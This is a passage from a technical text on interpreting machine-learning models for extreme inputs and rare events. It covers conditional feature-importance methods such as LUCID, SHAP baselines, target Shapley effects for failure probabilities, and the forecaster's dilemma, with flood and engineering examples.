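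In the Boston data, ZN's score depended heavily on the choice of repair. Shuffling the residuals of normal scores gave the score of 0.72. Borgonovo and colleagues also converted the data to normal scores and used knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features designed to preserve their relationships. This gave ZN a score of 54. Both methods are exact under a Gaussian copula, so the 75-fold difference suggests that this assumption, or the fit, was poor here.

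The third approach fits a probability density and draws replacements from it. Some methods fit a joint density for all the features and derive the conditional distribution from that, while others fit the conditional distribution directly.

### LUCID and its five simulated settings

LUCID, which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, applies conditional replacement to one input at a time. For squared differences, the score of feature $j$ is

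$$\mathrm{LUCID}_j(x)=E\left[\big(f(x_j',x_{-j})-f(x)\big)^2\right],\qquad x_j'\sim P(x_j\mid x_{-j})$$

Here $x_{-j}$ denotes the other features, which stay fixed, and $x_j'$ is a plausible replacement for $x_j$. Averaging the score over all inputs gives the conditional version of permutation importance, with the model's own output in place of the true outcome. LUCID therefore concerns only faithfulness to the model and cannot show whether a prediction is correct.

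The score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{LUCID}_j(x)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x_j',x_{-j})\big]}_{\text{dispersion}}+\underbrace{\big(f(x)-E[f(x_j',x_{-j})]\big)^2}_{\text{displacement}}$$

Dispersion measures how much the output varies across the plausible replacements. Displacement measures how far the actual output is from the average output across those replacements. The two are equal on average over the whole dataset but can differ greatly on a single input.

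In Wang and colleagues' "extreme tail" setting, the model returns $x_1$, plus 20 whenever $x_2$ is below its 1st percentile or above its 99th. A replacement for $x_2$ has a 2% chance of landing in the tail, so dispersion, the variance of the output over replacements, is 400 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 7.84 for every input. Displacement is the squared difference between the actual output and the average over replacements, and the score of $x_2$ is the sum of dispersion and displacement. On an ordinary input, the output is 0.4 below the average, so displacement is 0.16 and the score is 8. On a tail input, the output is 19.6 above the average, so displacement is 384.16 and the score is 392.

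Dispersion can therefore draw attention to a tail effect even on an ordinary day. A score based only on displacement gives $x_2$ 0.16 on ordinary days, usually less than it gives $x_1$. Wang and colleagues calculate that ranking by displacement alone would change the order of the two features on 67.4% of inputs. The global score of $x_2$ is 15.68, which doesn't describe either ordinary or unusual days well.

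Their five settings each contain 5,000 observations. The true scores follow from the formulas, so anyone can measure an estimator's error directly.

| Setting | How the features are related | Model output | True score of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Three independent normal features | $x_1$ if $x_3>0$, otherwise $x_2$ | $x_1^2+1$ if $x_3>0$, otherwise 0 |
| Correlated | $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 | $x_1$ | $0.19+(x_1-0.9x_2)^2$ |
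| Changing spread | $x_1$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\lvert x_2\rvert$ | $x_1$ | $x_1^2+x_2^2$ |
| Interaction | $x_1$ averages 2 if $x_2$ and $x_3$ have opposite signs, otherwise −2 | $x_1$ | 1 plus the squared distance of $x_1$ from that average |
| Extreme tail | $x_1$ has variance 2 if $x_2>0$, otherwise 1 | $x_1$, plus 20 if $\lvert x_2\rvert>2.326$ | $x_1^2$ plus that variance |

Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing replacements. LUCID's estimator fits the conditional density with DR-BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees. Quantile replacement and plain shuffling ignore the other features. The errors below are mean squared differences between the estimated and true scores of $x_1$.

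| Replacement method | Switch | Correlated | Changing spread | Interaction | Extreme tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted conditional density (LUCID's own) | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.449 | 0.401 | 0.066 |
| Fitted joint density | 0.144 | 0.005 | 0.454 | 1.298 | 0.185 |
| Subgroups | 0.008 | 0.015 | 1.173 | 83.329 | 0.036 |
| Shuffled residuals | 0.590 | 0.011 | 2.685 | 1.809 | 0.849 |
| Shuffled residuals of normal scores | 0.543 | 0.011 | 2.485 | 4.315 | 0.851 |
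| Quantile replacement | 0.001 | 4.460 | 2.060 | 83.673 | 0.251 |
| Plain shuffling | 0.008 | 4.431 | 2.065 | 83.135 | 0.269 |

LUCID's own estimator has the best average rank, 1.8 out of 7, and the average was the same when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison over 50 random seeds. It is also the only method that never does badly. The subgroup method has small errors in three settings but is no better than plain shuffling under the interaction, because it forms groups by splitting on one feature at a time and neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ alone is informative about $x_1$. Adding up to 20 irrelevant features sharply increased the errors of the joint density but hardly affected LUCID's own estimator.

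In the "extreme tail" column, the subgroup method has the lower error, 0.036 against 0.066. The averages over the 50 seeds were 0.051 and 0.087. This is weaker evidence about rare inputs than it looks, because the errors are for $x_1$ and the jump in the tail depends on $x_2$. Replacing $x_1$ never moves an input into or out of the tail. An estimator only has to capture the change in the variance of $x_1$ from 1 to 2 where $x_2$ crosses zero. That change is in the middle of the data, and a single split can capture it. Plain shuffling uses the average variance of 1.5 everywhere, which accounts for about 0.25 of its 0.269 error.

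Estimating the score of $x_2$ would have been a harder test. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 replacements per input, of which about 20 would land in the tail. Even with the exact conditional distribution, that number would vary by chance, giving the score of 8 a standard deviation of about 1.8, or a mean squared error of about 3.1. A fitted density that put 1% of replacements in the tail instead of 2% would halve the score on ordinary inputs, from 8 to 4, but barely change it on tail inputs, from 392 to 396. The warning on ordinary days is therefore the part most sensitive to a poor estimate of the tail.

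The setting with a changing spread is more informative about unusual inputs. Residual methods reuse the same pool of residuals everywhere, which amounts to assuming that $x_1$ always varies by the same amount. Even with a perfect regression, their score is $x_1^2+1$ when it should be $x_1^2+x_2^2$. Both average 2 over the whole dataset, so the global score is exactly right. Among inputs with $x_2=3$, however, the true average is 18 and the residual method gives 10. Near $x_2=0$, the true average is close to 0 and the method gives about 1. Checking only the global score would therefore miss that the method understates the feature's importance on the inputs where the feature varies most.

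In the switch setting, local scores can be wrong for a different reason. Wang and colleagues found that SHAP gives $x_1$ a nonzero score even when $x_3$ is negative and the model does not use $x_1$. This happens because SHAP averages over cases in which $x_3$ is still unknown, and $x_1$ would matter in half of those cases. The Shapley formula gives $x_1$ a score of $x_1/4$ when $x_3$ is negative.

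Moving the switch into the tail makes this leakage worse. Suppose the model returns $x_1$ on 99% of inputs and $x_2$ when $x_3$ is above its 99th percentile. On a tail input, $x_1$ has no effect on the output, and LUCID gives it a score of exactly zero. The SHAP values are $0.495\,x_1$ for $x_1$ and $0.505\,x_2$ for $x_2$, so if both features equal 2, SHAP gives them nearly the same credit for a prediction that depends on $x_2$ alone.

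### Baselines and blanked-out features

SHAP treats some features as unknown, but most models cannot run with missing values. The analyst has to fill them in, perhaps with zeros, feature averages, or values from other examples. The scores then reflect the model's response to the filled-in values as well as to the real input.

In the toy river model, rain's score for the 30 mm storm is 10 when the baseline is the four-day average. The score is 15 when the baseline is zero rain, and 0 when it is another 30 mm storm. Each score is correct for its own baseline, so a score means little unless the baseline is stated with it.

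A well-chosen baseline can make a score more useful for extreme inputs. If the baseline for the 200 mm day is the 30 mm storm, with the same 8 mm of snowmelt, rain scores 85 in the original river model. It scores 0 instead of 10 in the flat model, which predicts the same flow for both storms. This comparison works because the score equals the difference between the model's two predictions.

In the Boston regression, fillers produced a badly misleading explanation. The model predicted 6.0 for a house with a market value of 8.8, on a scale where the average is about 22.5. Borgonovo and colleagues found that the SHAP value of the house's property-tax rate was 448. The scores must add up to the prediction, so other features must have large negative scores that cancel this one. The team found that some of the predictions behind the score were as low as −1,000, because filling in the unknown features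 had created houses unlike any in the data. The prediction for the real house was off by only 2.8, so anyone who judged the model by this explanation would have blamed it for behaviour that it shows only on impossible houses.

### Marginal or conditional replacement

Plain shuffling is a form of marginal replacement, which replaces a feature's value with one from anywhere in the dataset, regardless of the other features. Defenders of marginal replacement want to explain the model's function, including how it behaves on unusual combinations of features. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the marginal score based on squared changes in output is zero if and only if the output does not depend on the feature. Those who prefer conditional replacement object that a score should not depend on unrealistic inputs, such as pregnant men or houses with negative prices.

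SHAP with conditional replacement can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model's output is $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. If $x_2$ is learned before $x_1$, the expected output changes from 0 to $\rho x_2$, because $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$. If $x_2$ is learned after $x_1$, the expected output doesn't change. The SHAP value of $x_2$ is the average of these two changes, $\rho x_2/2$. When $\rho=0.9$ and both features equal 2, the output is 2, and the SHAP value of $x_2$ is 0.9 with conditional replacement and 0 with marginal replacement.

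The fault comes from combining conditional expectations with the Shapley formula. LUCID also uses conditional replacement, but it changes one feature while keeping the others at their actual values, so an unused feature always scores zero. However, a feature that the model relies on completely can score close to zero if the other features nearly determine its value. In the correlated setting, $x_1$ is the only feature that the model uses, but its global score is 0.38 under conditional replacement, compared with 2 under marginal replacement. In the ten-feature simulation, the conditional scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ fall from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises to 0.9, which puts both below $x_7$, a feature with half their coefficient.

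The appropriate kind of replacement depends on which failure worries the user. If two rain gauges nearly always agree and a model uses only one, that gauge has a tiny conditional score because it adds little information to the other. Its marginal score is large, which is more useful if the gauge might break and report random values, because the strange combinations produced by shuffling are then realistic. Scoring both gauges as a group, which LUCID allows, would show that the pair matters, but not which gauge the model depends on.

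A local conditional score also helps spot unusual combinations of feature values. In the correlated setting with $x_1 = 2$, the true LUCID score of $x_1$ is 0.23 when $x_2$ is also 2. The score is 14.63 when $x_2$ is −2, which is unusual because the two features normally have the same sign. Marginal replacement gives 5 in both cases.

Neither kind of replacement is a good way to explore combinations that could occur but haven't yet. A conditional method will rarely generate heavy rain on a deep snowpack, for example. Marginal replacement might generate it, but would also generate many impossible combinations, at frequencies set by the shuffle rather than the climate. Hooker and Mentch point out a related limit of methods that rely on the model's slope near real inputs. If the output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold far from the data, these methods give that feature a low score everywhere.

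### Simulated tails and real ones

The simulated tails are easier to study than real ones. The "extreme tail" setting has about 100 tail cases among its 5,000 observations, and the output jumps by the same amount in all of them. A flood record may contain one comparable event or none. Wang and colleagues also used the known formulas as the models to be explained, so the reported errors measure only how well each method explains a given function, not how a trained model would behave in a tail it had hardly seen.

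The assumed dependence between features also matters more in the tail. Under a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, the chance that one feature is extreme when the other is falls towards zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises. Real extremes can still occur together, for instance when one large storm system brings heavy rain to every gauge in a basin. Replacement values based on normal scores could then look realistic for most of the data but still break up the combinations that cause floods.

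Wang and colleagues prove that LUCID's estimates approach the true scores as the fitted density improves, but the guarantee covers only the error averaged over all inputs, so errors could still be large on a very small share of them. LUCID also reports intervals for each score. In the simulation with a changing spread, slightly fewer than 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true score, mainly because observations in the tails were sparse and widely scattered. This check is impossible on real data because the true conditional distribution is unknown.

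Outside the observed range, the replacement values depend on the method's assumptions. Borgonovo and colleagues' normal scores never produce a value outside that range. LUCID's fitted density can, but its shape there comes from normal curves that can't be checked against observations. An optional setting in the code limits replacements to the observed range plus 10% on each side. For the Swiss flood network's training data, that would allow daily rainfall of up to about 257 mm. A flood model whose response levels off at 300 mm would then get the same scores as one whose response keeps rising.

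## Measuring which inputs drive a rare event

Attribution methods divide a model's output or error among its inputs. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and aircraft often want to know only which inputs determine whether a system fails. They mostly use simulators, programs that calculate a physical process from its equations, because pushing a real reactor or aircraft to failure would be dangerous or impossible.

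In these studies, a failure is an output above a chosen threshold $t$. If $f$ is the simulator and $X$ stands for its uncertain inputs, the probability of failure is

$$p=P\big(f(X)>t\big)$$

For a river, $f(X)$ could be the highest water level of the year and $t$ the height of the dyke. The calculation also needs a probability distribution for the inputs, such as flow and friction, that specifies how often each combination occurs.

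### Target and conditional sensitivity

In *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, Raguet and Marrel (2018) distinguish target sensitivity, which is how much each input influences whether a rare event such as a failure occurs, from conditional sensitivity, which is how much each input influences the output once the event has occurred. They warn that the two "can widely differ".

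Suppose a pond drains through a culvert. Debris blocks the culvert in 1% of storms, which raises the water by 3 m. Rain independently adds between 0 and 1 m, with every amount equally likely, and any level above 2 m is a flood.

| What varies | Share due to the blockage | Share due to rain |
|---|---|---|
| Water level over all storms | 52% | 48% |
| Whether a flood occurs (target) | 100% | 0% |
| Water level during floods (conditional) | 0% | 100% |

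The pond floods if and only if debris blocks the culvert, so rain has no influence on whether a flood occurs. During a flood the culvert is always blocked, and only rain moves the level between 3 and 4 m. Keeping the culvert clear would therefore prevent floods, but choosing the height of a wall requires knowing about rain. The ordinary shares in the top row are of little use for either purpose.

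Neither kind of sensitivity shows whether high or low values of an input lead to failure. Raguet and Marrel point out that finding which inputs contribute to a failure is a different task from finding which of their values are responsible. They trace target sensitivity to a 1980 environmental study by Spear and Hornberger, whose method does give some information about which values are responsible. It compared each input's distribution in the runs that reached a critical outcome with its distribution in all the other runs.

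### Dividing up the variance of an event

The Sobol index is a standard measure of ordinary sensitivity. It is the share of the output's variance that an input explains on its own. The target version replaces the output with an indicator, which is 1 if the failure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The indicator's variance is $p(1-p)$, so for a group $A$ of inputs and a failure $F$, the index is

$$S_A=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[P(F\mid X_A)\big]}{p(1-p)}$$

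The numerator measures how much the probability of failure varies with the inputs in $A$. The index is 0 if knowing these inputs never changes that probability, and 1 if they fully determine whether failure occurs.

Single inputs often have low target indices because many failures need several things to go wrong together. Suppose a failure requires two independent faults, each with a probability of 1%. If one fault is present, the probability of failure rises only from 0.01% to 1%, so each fault has an index of about 0.01. The interaction between the two faults accounts for the other 98% of the variance.

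*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) uses the Shapley formula to divide the effect of such combinations among the inputs. Its target Shapley effects use $S_A$ where SHAP uses an expected prediction, so they explain the variance of an event over all inputs instead of a single output. The shares are never negative and always add up to 100%, even when inputs are correlated and ordinary Sobol indices can no longer be interpreted as shares. In the example with two faults, each fault receives 50%.

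A single share per input doesn't show whether one bad input is enough to cause the failure or several must combine. Il Idrissi and colleagues demonstrate this with a sum of three independent and equally important inputs. Each input's target Shapley effect is a third at every threshold, but as the threshold rises, more of the variance comes from the interaction of all three.

Target shares can still reveal tail behaviour that a global ranking misses. In the earlier toy model, $x_1+5\max(x_2-c,0)$, the second feature matters only in the top 1% of its range. It explains 5% of the output's variance, and $x_1$ explains 95%. But for the event that the output exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 0.11%, the target Shapley effects are about 80% for $x_2$ and 20% for $x_1$. Changing the plus sign to a minus cuts the probability to about 0.003% and the share of $x_2$ to less than 1%. Target Shapley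 effects distinguish the two versions, unlike mean absolute SHAP values, because the event depends on whether $x_2$ raises or lowers the output. They can do this only if the sampled inputs include values of $x_2$ above $c$.

Correlation can give an input a target share even when the model does not use it. Il Idrissi and colleagues tested the model $x_1+6x_2+4x_3$ with a fourth input that was correlated with $x_2$ but absent from the formula. The fourth input's target share grew as the correlation strengthened. SHAP with conditional replacement can credit an unused feature in the same way. They advise analysts to examine the correlations first and to remove inputs that the model does not use. Unused inputs are easy to identify in a published formula but harder to identify in a large network.

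### A river and its dyke

Their main case is a simplified model of a river beside a dyke 54.5 m high. It calculates the year's highest water level as

$$\text{level}=Z_v+\left(\frac{Q}{B\,K_s\sqrt{(Z_m-Z_v)/L}}\right)^{3/5}$$

The friction coefficient $K_s$ is higher for a smoother riverbed, which carries the water away faster. Il Idrissi and colleagues set moderate correlations between three pairs of inputs, including 0.5 between flow and friction. Using ten million runs, they estimated a 0.45% chance per year that the river would top the dyke, or about once in 220 years. They then estimated the target shares from samples of 200,000 runs.

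| Input | Assumed values | Target share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow of the year, $Q$ | 500 to 3,000 m³/s | 24.3% |
| Friction coefficient, $K_s$ | Average 30, standard deviation 7 | 22.6% |
| Downstream level, $Z_v$ | 49 to 51 m | 16.7% |
| Upstream level, $Z_m$ | 54 to 56 m | About 12% |
| Length of the stretch, $L$ | 4,990 to 5,010 m | About 12% |
| River width, $B$ | 295 to 305 m | About 12% |

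For the ordinary water level, Il Idrissi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis with correlated inputs in which flow and the downstream level had the most influence. They report the ranking from that analysis but not the percentages. In the target analysis, friction ranks above the downstream level, and they attribute friction's larger share to interactions between the inputs.

Friction matters so much for floods because, in the formula, high flow alone is not enough to cause one. With every other input at its central value, the largest permitted flow, 3,000 m³/s, raises the river only to 54.1 m, too low to top the dyke. A flood also needs another unfavourable input, such as a low friction coefficient. At 2,500 m³/s, lowering that coefficient from 30 to 20 raises the water from 53.7 to 54.7 m, enough to top the dyke.

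The 12% share for the length of the stretch is much less believable. Going from the shortest length to the longest changes the water's depth by about 0.1%, or 5 mm in a typical flood, which will rarely affect whether the river tops the dyke. Length is correlated with width, so some of width's effect could be attributed to length, but that effect is small too.

The estimation method is a more likely explanation. It estimates what length adds once the other five inputs are known by comparing the flood outcomes of runs in which those five inputs are nearly the same. Each sample had only about 900 floods, so close matches would have been scarce. If two poorly matched runs have different outcomes because their flows differ, the method attributes the difference to length. Il Idrissi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 300 times, and the results for flow and friction varied by only about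 1.3 percentage points. Repetition reveals random scatter but not an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction.

### The cost of finding failures

Plain sampling draws inputs at random from their distribution, runs the simulator on each draw and counts the failures. The relative error of the estimated probability is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For an event of probability $10^{-r}$, that takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*). At one minute per run, estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 this accurately would take nearly two years, and some industrial simulators need days for a single run.

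Finding which inputs drive the failures takes more computation. The Shapley formula requires an index for every group of inputs, which means 62 groups for the six river inputs, 1,022 for ten inputs and more than a billion for 30. Analysts usually reduce the computation by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which inputs can join a group.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing inputs from a different distribution, one that produces failures often, and correcting for the change. If $q$ is the real density of the inputs and $g$ the density used for sampling, each failure counts with a weight of $q/g$:

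$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)>t\big]\,\frac{q(x_i)}{g(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim g$$

Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability with a 10% error. If the analyst draws from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead, half the draws are failures, each with a tiny weight, and about 450 runs are enough.

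That example is easy because the analyst already knows where the failures are. The ideal sampling density is the real one restricted to failures, but constructing it requires the probability that the analyst is trying to estimate. In practice, the sampler draws a batch, keeps the points with the highest outputs, moves towards them and repeats the process. If the system can fail in two very different ways, a sampler that settles on one may rarely draw the other, and the estimated probability will probably be too low.

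*Shapley Effect Estimation in Reliability-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis with Correlated Inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) uses importance sampling to estimate target Shapley effects. One of its tests is a beam fixed at one end, which fails if its tip moves more than 6.6 cm. The probability of failure is about 1.5%, so the event is not very rare. A much larger calculation gave reference shares of 28.2% for one side of the beam's cross-section, 25.4% for the other side, 21.4% for the beam's length, and 14.6%, 10.3% and 0.1% for the other three inputs.

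With 20,000 runs, plain sampling ranked the two sides of the cross-section in the wrong order, although it would have found about 300 failures. Importance sampling ranked them correctly with the same number of runs, and its estimates varied less. Some of these estimates still missed the reference values when Demange-Chryst and colleagues reused existing runs and matched similar ones, the technique used for the river results. They explain that without importance sampling, the failures lie in the tail, where neighbouring points are far apart, so the matches are poor where they are most needed.

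### Working from one sample of failures

Matching gets worse as the number of inputs grows, and Monteiro and colleagues avoid it by rewriting the target index. Their version compares how the inputs are distributed among failures with how they are distributed overall:

$$S_A=\frac{p}{1-p}\left(E_F\left[\frac{q_A^F(X_A)}{q_A(X_A)}\right]-1\right)$$

Here $q_A$ is the ordinary density of the inputs in $A$, $q_A^F$ is their density among failures, and $E_F$ is the average over failures. In the culvert example, a blockage occurs in 1% of storms but in every flood, so the ratio $q_A^F/q_A$ is 100 and the index is (0.01 / 0.99) × 99 = 1. Rain has the same distribution in floods as in other storms, so its ratio is 1 and its index is 0.

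The formula needs only the failure probability, the known distribution of the inputs and a set of failure points. The method splits the points in half, fits a density to one half and averages the ratio over the other. It repeats this for the groups of inputs that arise in randomly selected orders. These steps require no further simulator runs, but finding the failure points can take a great many.

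To estimate the error, Monteiro and colleagues reshuffle which points go into each half and record how far an input's contributions range. If that range is $r$ and the method uses $M$ random orders, the error bound at 95% confidence is

$$\varepsilon=r\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2M}}$$

With 100 orders and a range of 0.2, the bound is ±2.7 percentage points, which is wide for a model with 30 inputs, where the average share per input is only 3.3%. The bound also describes only the scatter around the method's own average, so the true share can lie well outside it if the fitted density is systematically wrong. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general guarantee for the density.

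The first test used a linear formula with 30 correlated normal inputs and a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. Four inputs had coefficients between 10 and 20, and most of the others had a coefficient of 1. Estimates from 5,000 failure points and 100 orderings of the inputs were close to the reference values, except for one input whose share was correct only to within an order of magnitude. Fitting the density as a mixture of five normal distributions gave the best results and took about an hour and a half. A neural density model took 26 hours and was less accurate on the large shares.

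The second test was a model of forest fires with ten inputs, including wind speed, slope and fuel moisture. A failure was a fire front advancing faster than 60 cm per second, which had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Monteiro and colleagues used 5,400 failure points; plain sampling would need about 54 million runs to find that many. The three ways of fitting the density gave results that agreed with one another but not with the reference values. The team suggests that all three made a similar error with the complicated input distributions, or that the random orders were a poor selection. Without the reference values, an analyst could easily have taken the agreement as evidence that the results were accurate.

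They also used the shares to follow an importance sampler as it closed in on a failure. One test function had 20 independent normal inputs, eight of which had no effect, and it included these terms:

$$20+5x_3x_4+x_9^3+5x_{13}+0.04(x_{16}-x_{20})^4+\dots$$

The output has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 100. At each step the sampler drew 10,000 points and kept the 3,000 with the highest outputs. The share of $x_{13}$ was large in the early steps and vanished by the end. The shares of $x_3$ and $x_4$ rose together, and the share of $x_9$ stayed about the same.

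The formula suggests that $x_9$ drives the rare event, although a reader might conclude that $x_3$ and $x_4$ do. The output has to gain 80 on top of the constant 20. The cube of $x_9$ supplies that alone whenever $x_9$ exceeds 4.31, which has a probability of about 8 in a million, close to the whole probability of failure. The product term supplies it alone with a probability of about 1 in 100 million. Monteiro and colleagues warn that each step's shares describe only the move from one threshold to the next. By the late steps, the sampler is drawing from a distribution far from the real one, so the shares at those steps can differ greatly from those for the original event.

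In a financial test with 18 positions and two shared risk factors, the probability of failure was about 1 in 10,000. One shared factor mattered mainly in the early steps, and the other mattered throughout. The individual positions showed no clear pattern. Two runs of the calculation gave somewhat different values but the same trends.

### Applying the measures to learned models

The mathematics treats $f$ as a black box, so it applies equally well to a model fitted to data. Computing time is often less of an obstacle, because many learned models can make a million predictions quickly. The harder problems are choosing the input distribution and working out what we can conclude about the real world from the results.

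Rare-event calculations depend heavily on the assumed tails of the input distributions. Il Idrissi and colleagues capped the river's flow at 3,000 m³/s. Without the cap, their flow distribution would exceed that value in 2.8% of years, more than six times the probability of a flood. It would exceed 3,600 m³/s in about 1% of years, which is enough to top the dyke when every other input is at its central value. Removing the cap would therefore make floods more likely and probably increase the share due to flow, even though the river model would be unchanged.

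Engineers can often base such assumptions on design standards or long experience. The user of a learned model usually has only the dataset, which contains few extreme cases, and must also decide which extremes can occur together. The number of inputs adds to the difficulty. A flood network that takes a year of daily values for five weather variables has 1,825 inputs, compared with 30 in the largest test by Monteiro and colleagues, and the values on neighbouring days are strongly related. Treating each variable's whole history as one input would cut the number to five, but the analyst would still need a realistic way to generate extreme weather sequences.

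Even with a perfect input distribution, target sensitivity identifies what drives the event in the model, which may differ from what drives it in reality. In the flat version of the toy river model, predicted flow stops rising with rain above 30 mm. If a flood is a flow above 25 mm, this version predicts one only when snowmelt exceeds 22.5 mm, because rain can contribute at most 15 mm to the flow. In the original model, 50 mm of rain causes a flood without any snowmelt. A target analysis of the flat version would correctly report that its floods depend on snowmelt. But if the original describes the real river, a town that relied on that analysis would overlook floods caused by rain alone.

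Sometimes a model cannot predict the event. If the threshold is above the highest value the Swiss flood network can predict, the failure probability is zero and the target index becomes zero divided by zero. That result is hard to overlook, but a model that underpredicts the worst floods and still occasionally crosses the threshold would return ordinary-looking shares.

A simulator's equations impose physical constraints even outside the range of the recorded data, although the simulator can still be wrong. A learned model may have no such constraints. An importance sampler moves towards inputs that produce high outputs, whatever the cause, so it can end up where the model extrapolates badly. The shares attributed to each input would then describe what drives the model's errors. Demange-Chryst and colleagues raise a related concern about surrogate models, which are fast approximations that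 engineers fit to slow simulators. A surrogate adds error that is hard to quantify, and fitting a good one gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

The failure points may be more useful than the shares. Each one is a set of inputs for which the model predicts a flood, and a hydrologist can judge whether those inputs could occur together and whether they should cause a flood. This check can expose false alarms but not floods that the model fails to predict, because the inputs that lead to those floods never enter the sample.

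Observed events can help an analyst study the events a model misses. Spear and Hornberger's comparison requires only a record of the inputs and of whether the event occurred, so an analyst can make it once for the days on which the model predicts a flood and again for the days on which the river flooded. If heavy rain is typical of the real floods but not of the predicted ones, the model is missing part of the link between heavy rain and flooding. Forty years of daily data contain about 146 days above the 99th percentile of flow, which is enough for a rough comparison one input at a time, but have only about a one-in-three chance of including a once-in-a-century flood.

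## Checking a model's learned relationships at the extremes of its data

Comparing inputs on flood days with inputs on other days is a sound way to learn what precedes floods. But judging a model's forecasts only on flood days is misleading, because selecting only those days makes good forecasts look bad. An analyst should therefore decide which cases to examine before looking at any curves or errors.

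### Why selecting by outcome distorts the assessment

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecast is $\mu$, an uninformed forecast is always 0, and a deliberately bad "extremist" forecast is $\mu+2.5$. The first two columns below give their mean squared errors, and the third follows from the formulas.

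| Forecast | All cases | Largest 5% of outcomes | Largest 5% of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.67 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 2.13 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 6.92 |

The extremist forecast has the lowest error on the largest outcomes. Most of those outcomes were large partly because the noise was high, which could not be predicted. They average 2.06, while the perfect forecast for the same cases averages 0.69. Adding 2.5 to every forecast roughly offsets the noise in these cases but makes the forecasts much less accurate everywhere else.

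Real forecasts show the same effect. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model with changing parameters and volatility scored best for both growth and inflation. When they kept only the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total, a simpler model with constant volatility appeared best for growth. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible.

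Evaluating forecasts only when an extreme outcome occurs also rewards exaggeration. In an example from *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), people ask whether a forecast was good only after a shop sells out of strawberries by midday. Forecasters who expect this benefit from predicting sell-outs too often, because nobody checks the false alarms.

Selecting cases by inputs known beforehand avoids the distortion, as the last column of the table shows, because the noise does not affect which cases are selected. The same applies when ranking features separately for extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues show that selecting by the forecast is also safe, but it leaves out storms that the model badly underestimates. Selecting by rainfall would keep those storms, but it would miss floods after moderate rain unless the analyst also selected by soil moisture.

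If the model predicts probabilities, the analyst can keep every case and give more weight to high outcomes. One score that does this is

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, $y$ is the actual outcome, and the weight $w(z)$ can be 1 above a flood threshold and 0 below it. On a day without a flood, the score still penalizes a model that gave floods a high probability. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the perfect forecast in the simulation scores 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the extremist one 0.575, where lower is better. This restores the correct order, but the first two scores are nearly equal. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that using weighted scores instead of ordinary ones did little to improve statistical tests. They know of no similar fix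 for single-number forecasts.

The distortion shrinks as outcomes become more predictable. Suppose 84% of the variance is predictable, matching the Swiss flood network's median efficiency of 0.84. In the same normal set-up, a perfect forecast would still average 0.33 standard deviations too low on the top 5% of outcomes and 0.54 too low on the top 0.1%. Some underprediction of record floods therefore does not necessarily mean the model is faulty. This distortion does not affect the evidence for a ceiling like the Swiss network's, because researchers can find the ceiling from the model's own calculations, without selecting any outcomes.

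### How few cases lie in the tail

Even a large dataset contains few extreme inputs. The table below shows 10,000 cases grouped by their value of one feature. The last column is the standard error of each group's average prediction error, assuming that errors on individual cases are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Range of the feature | Cases | Cases also in the top tenth of an independent second feature | Standard error |
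|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 95th percentile | 9,500 | 950 | 0.01 |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 400 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | 90 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 10 | 1 | 0.32 |

Only 10 cases lie above the 99.9th percentile. On average, one of them is also in the top tenth of the second feature, and there is a 35% chance that none is. The data therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the two features interact in the tail, for example whether extreme rain does more damage on a deep snowpack. Daily records contain even less information than the table suggests, since one long storm can account for several of the 10 days.

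### Drawing effect curves

An effect curve plots how the model's prediction changes as one feature changes. The common kinds differ in the values they use for the other features. A partial dependence curve sets feature $j$ to a value $z$ in every case, leaves the other features alone, and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(z,x_{i,-j})$$

In the toy river data, snowmelt averages 5 mm. At 200 mm of rain, the partial dependence is 103 mm for the original model and 18 mm for the flat version, so the curve distinguishes two models that had identical SHAP values. However, the analyst has to extend the plot that far. By default, the widely used Python library scikit-learn draws partial dependence only between a feature's 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves out the tail.

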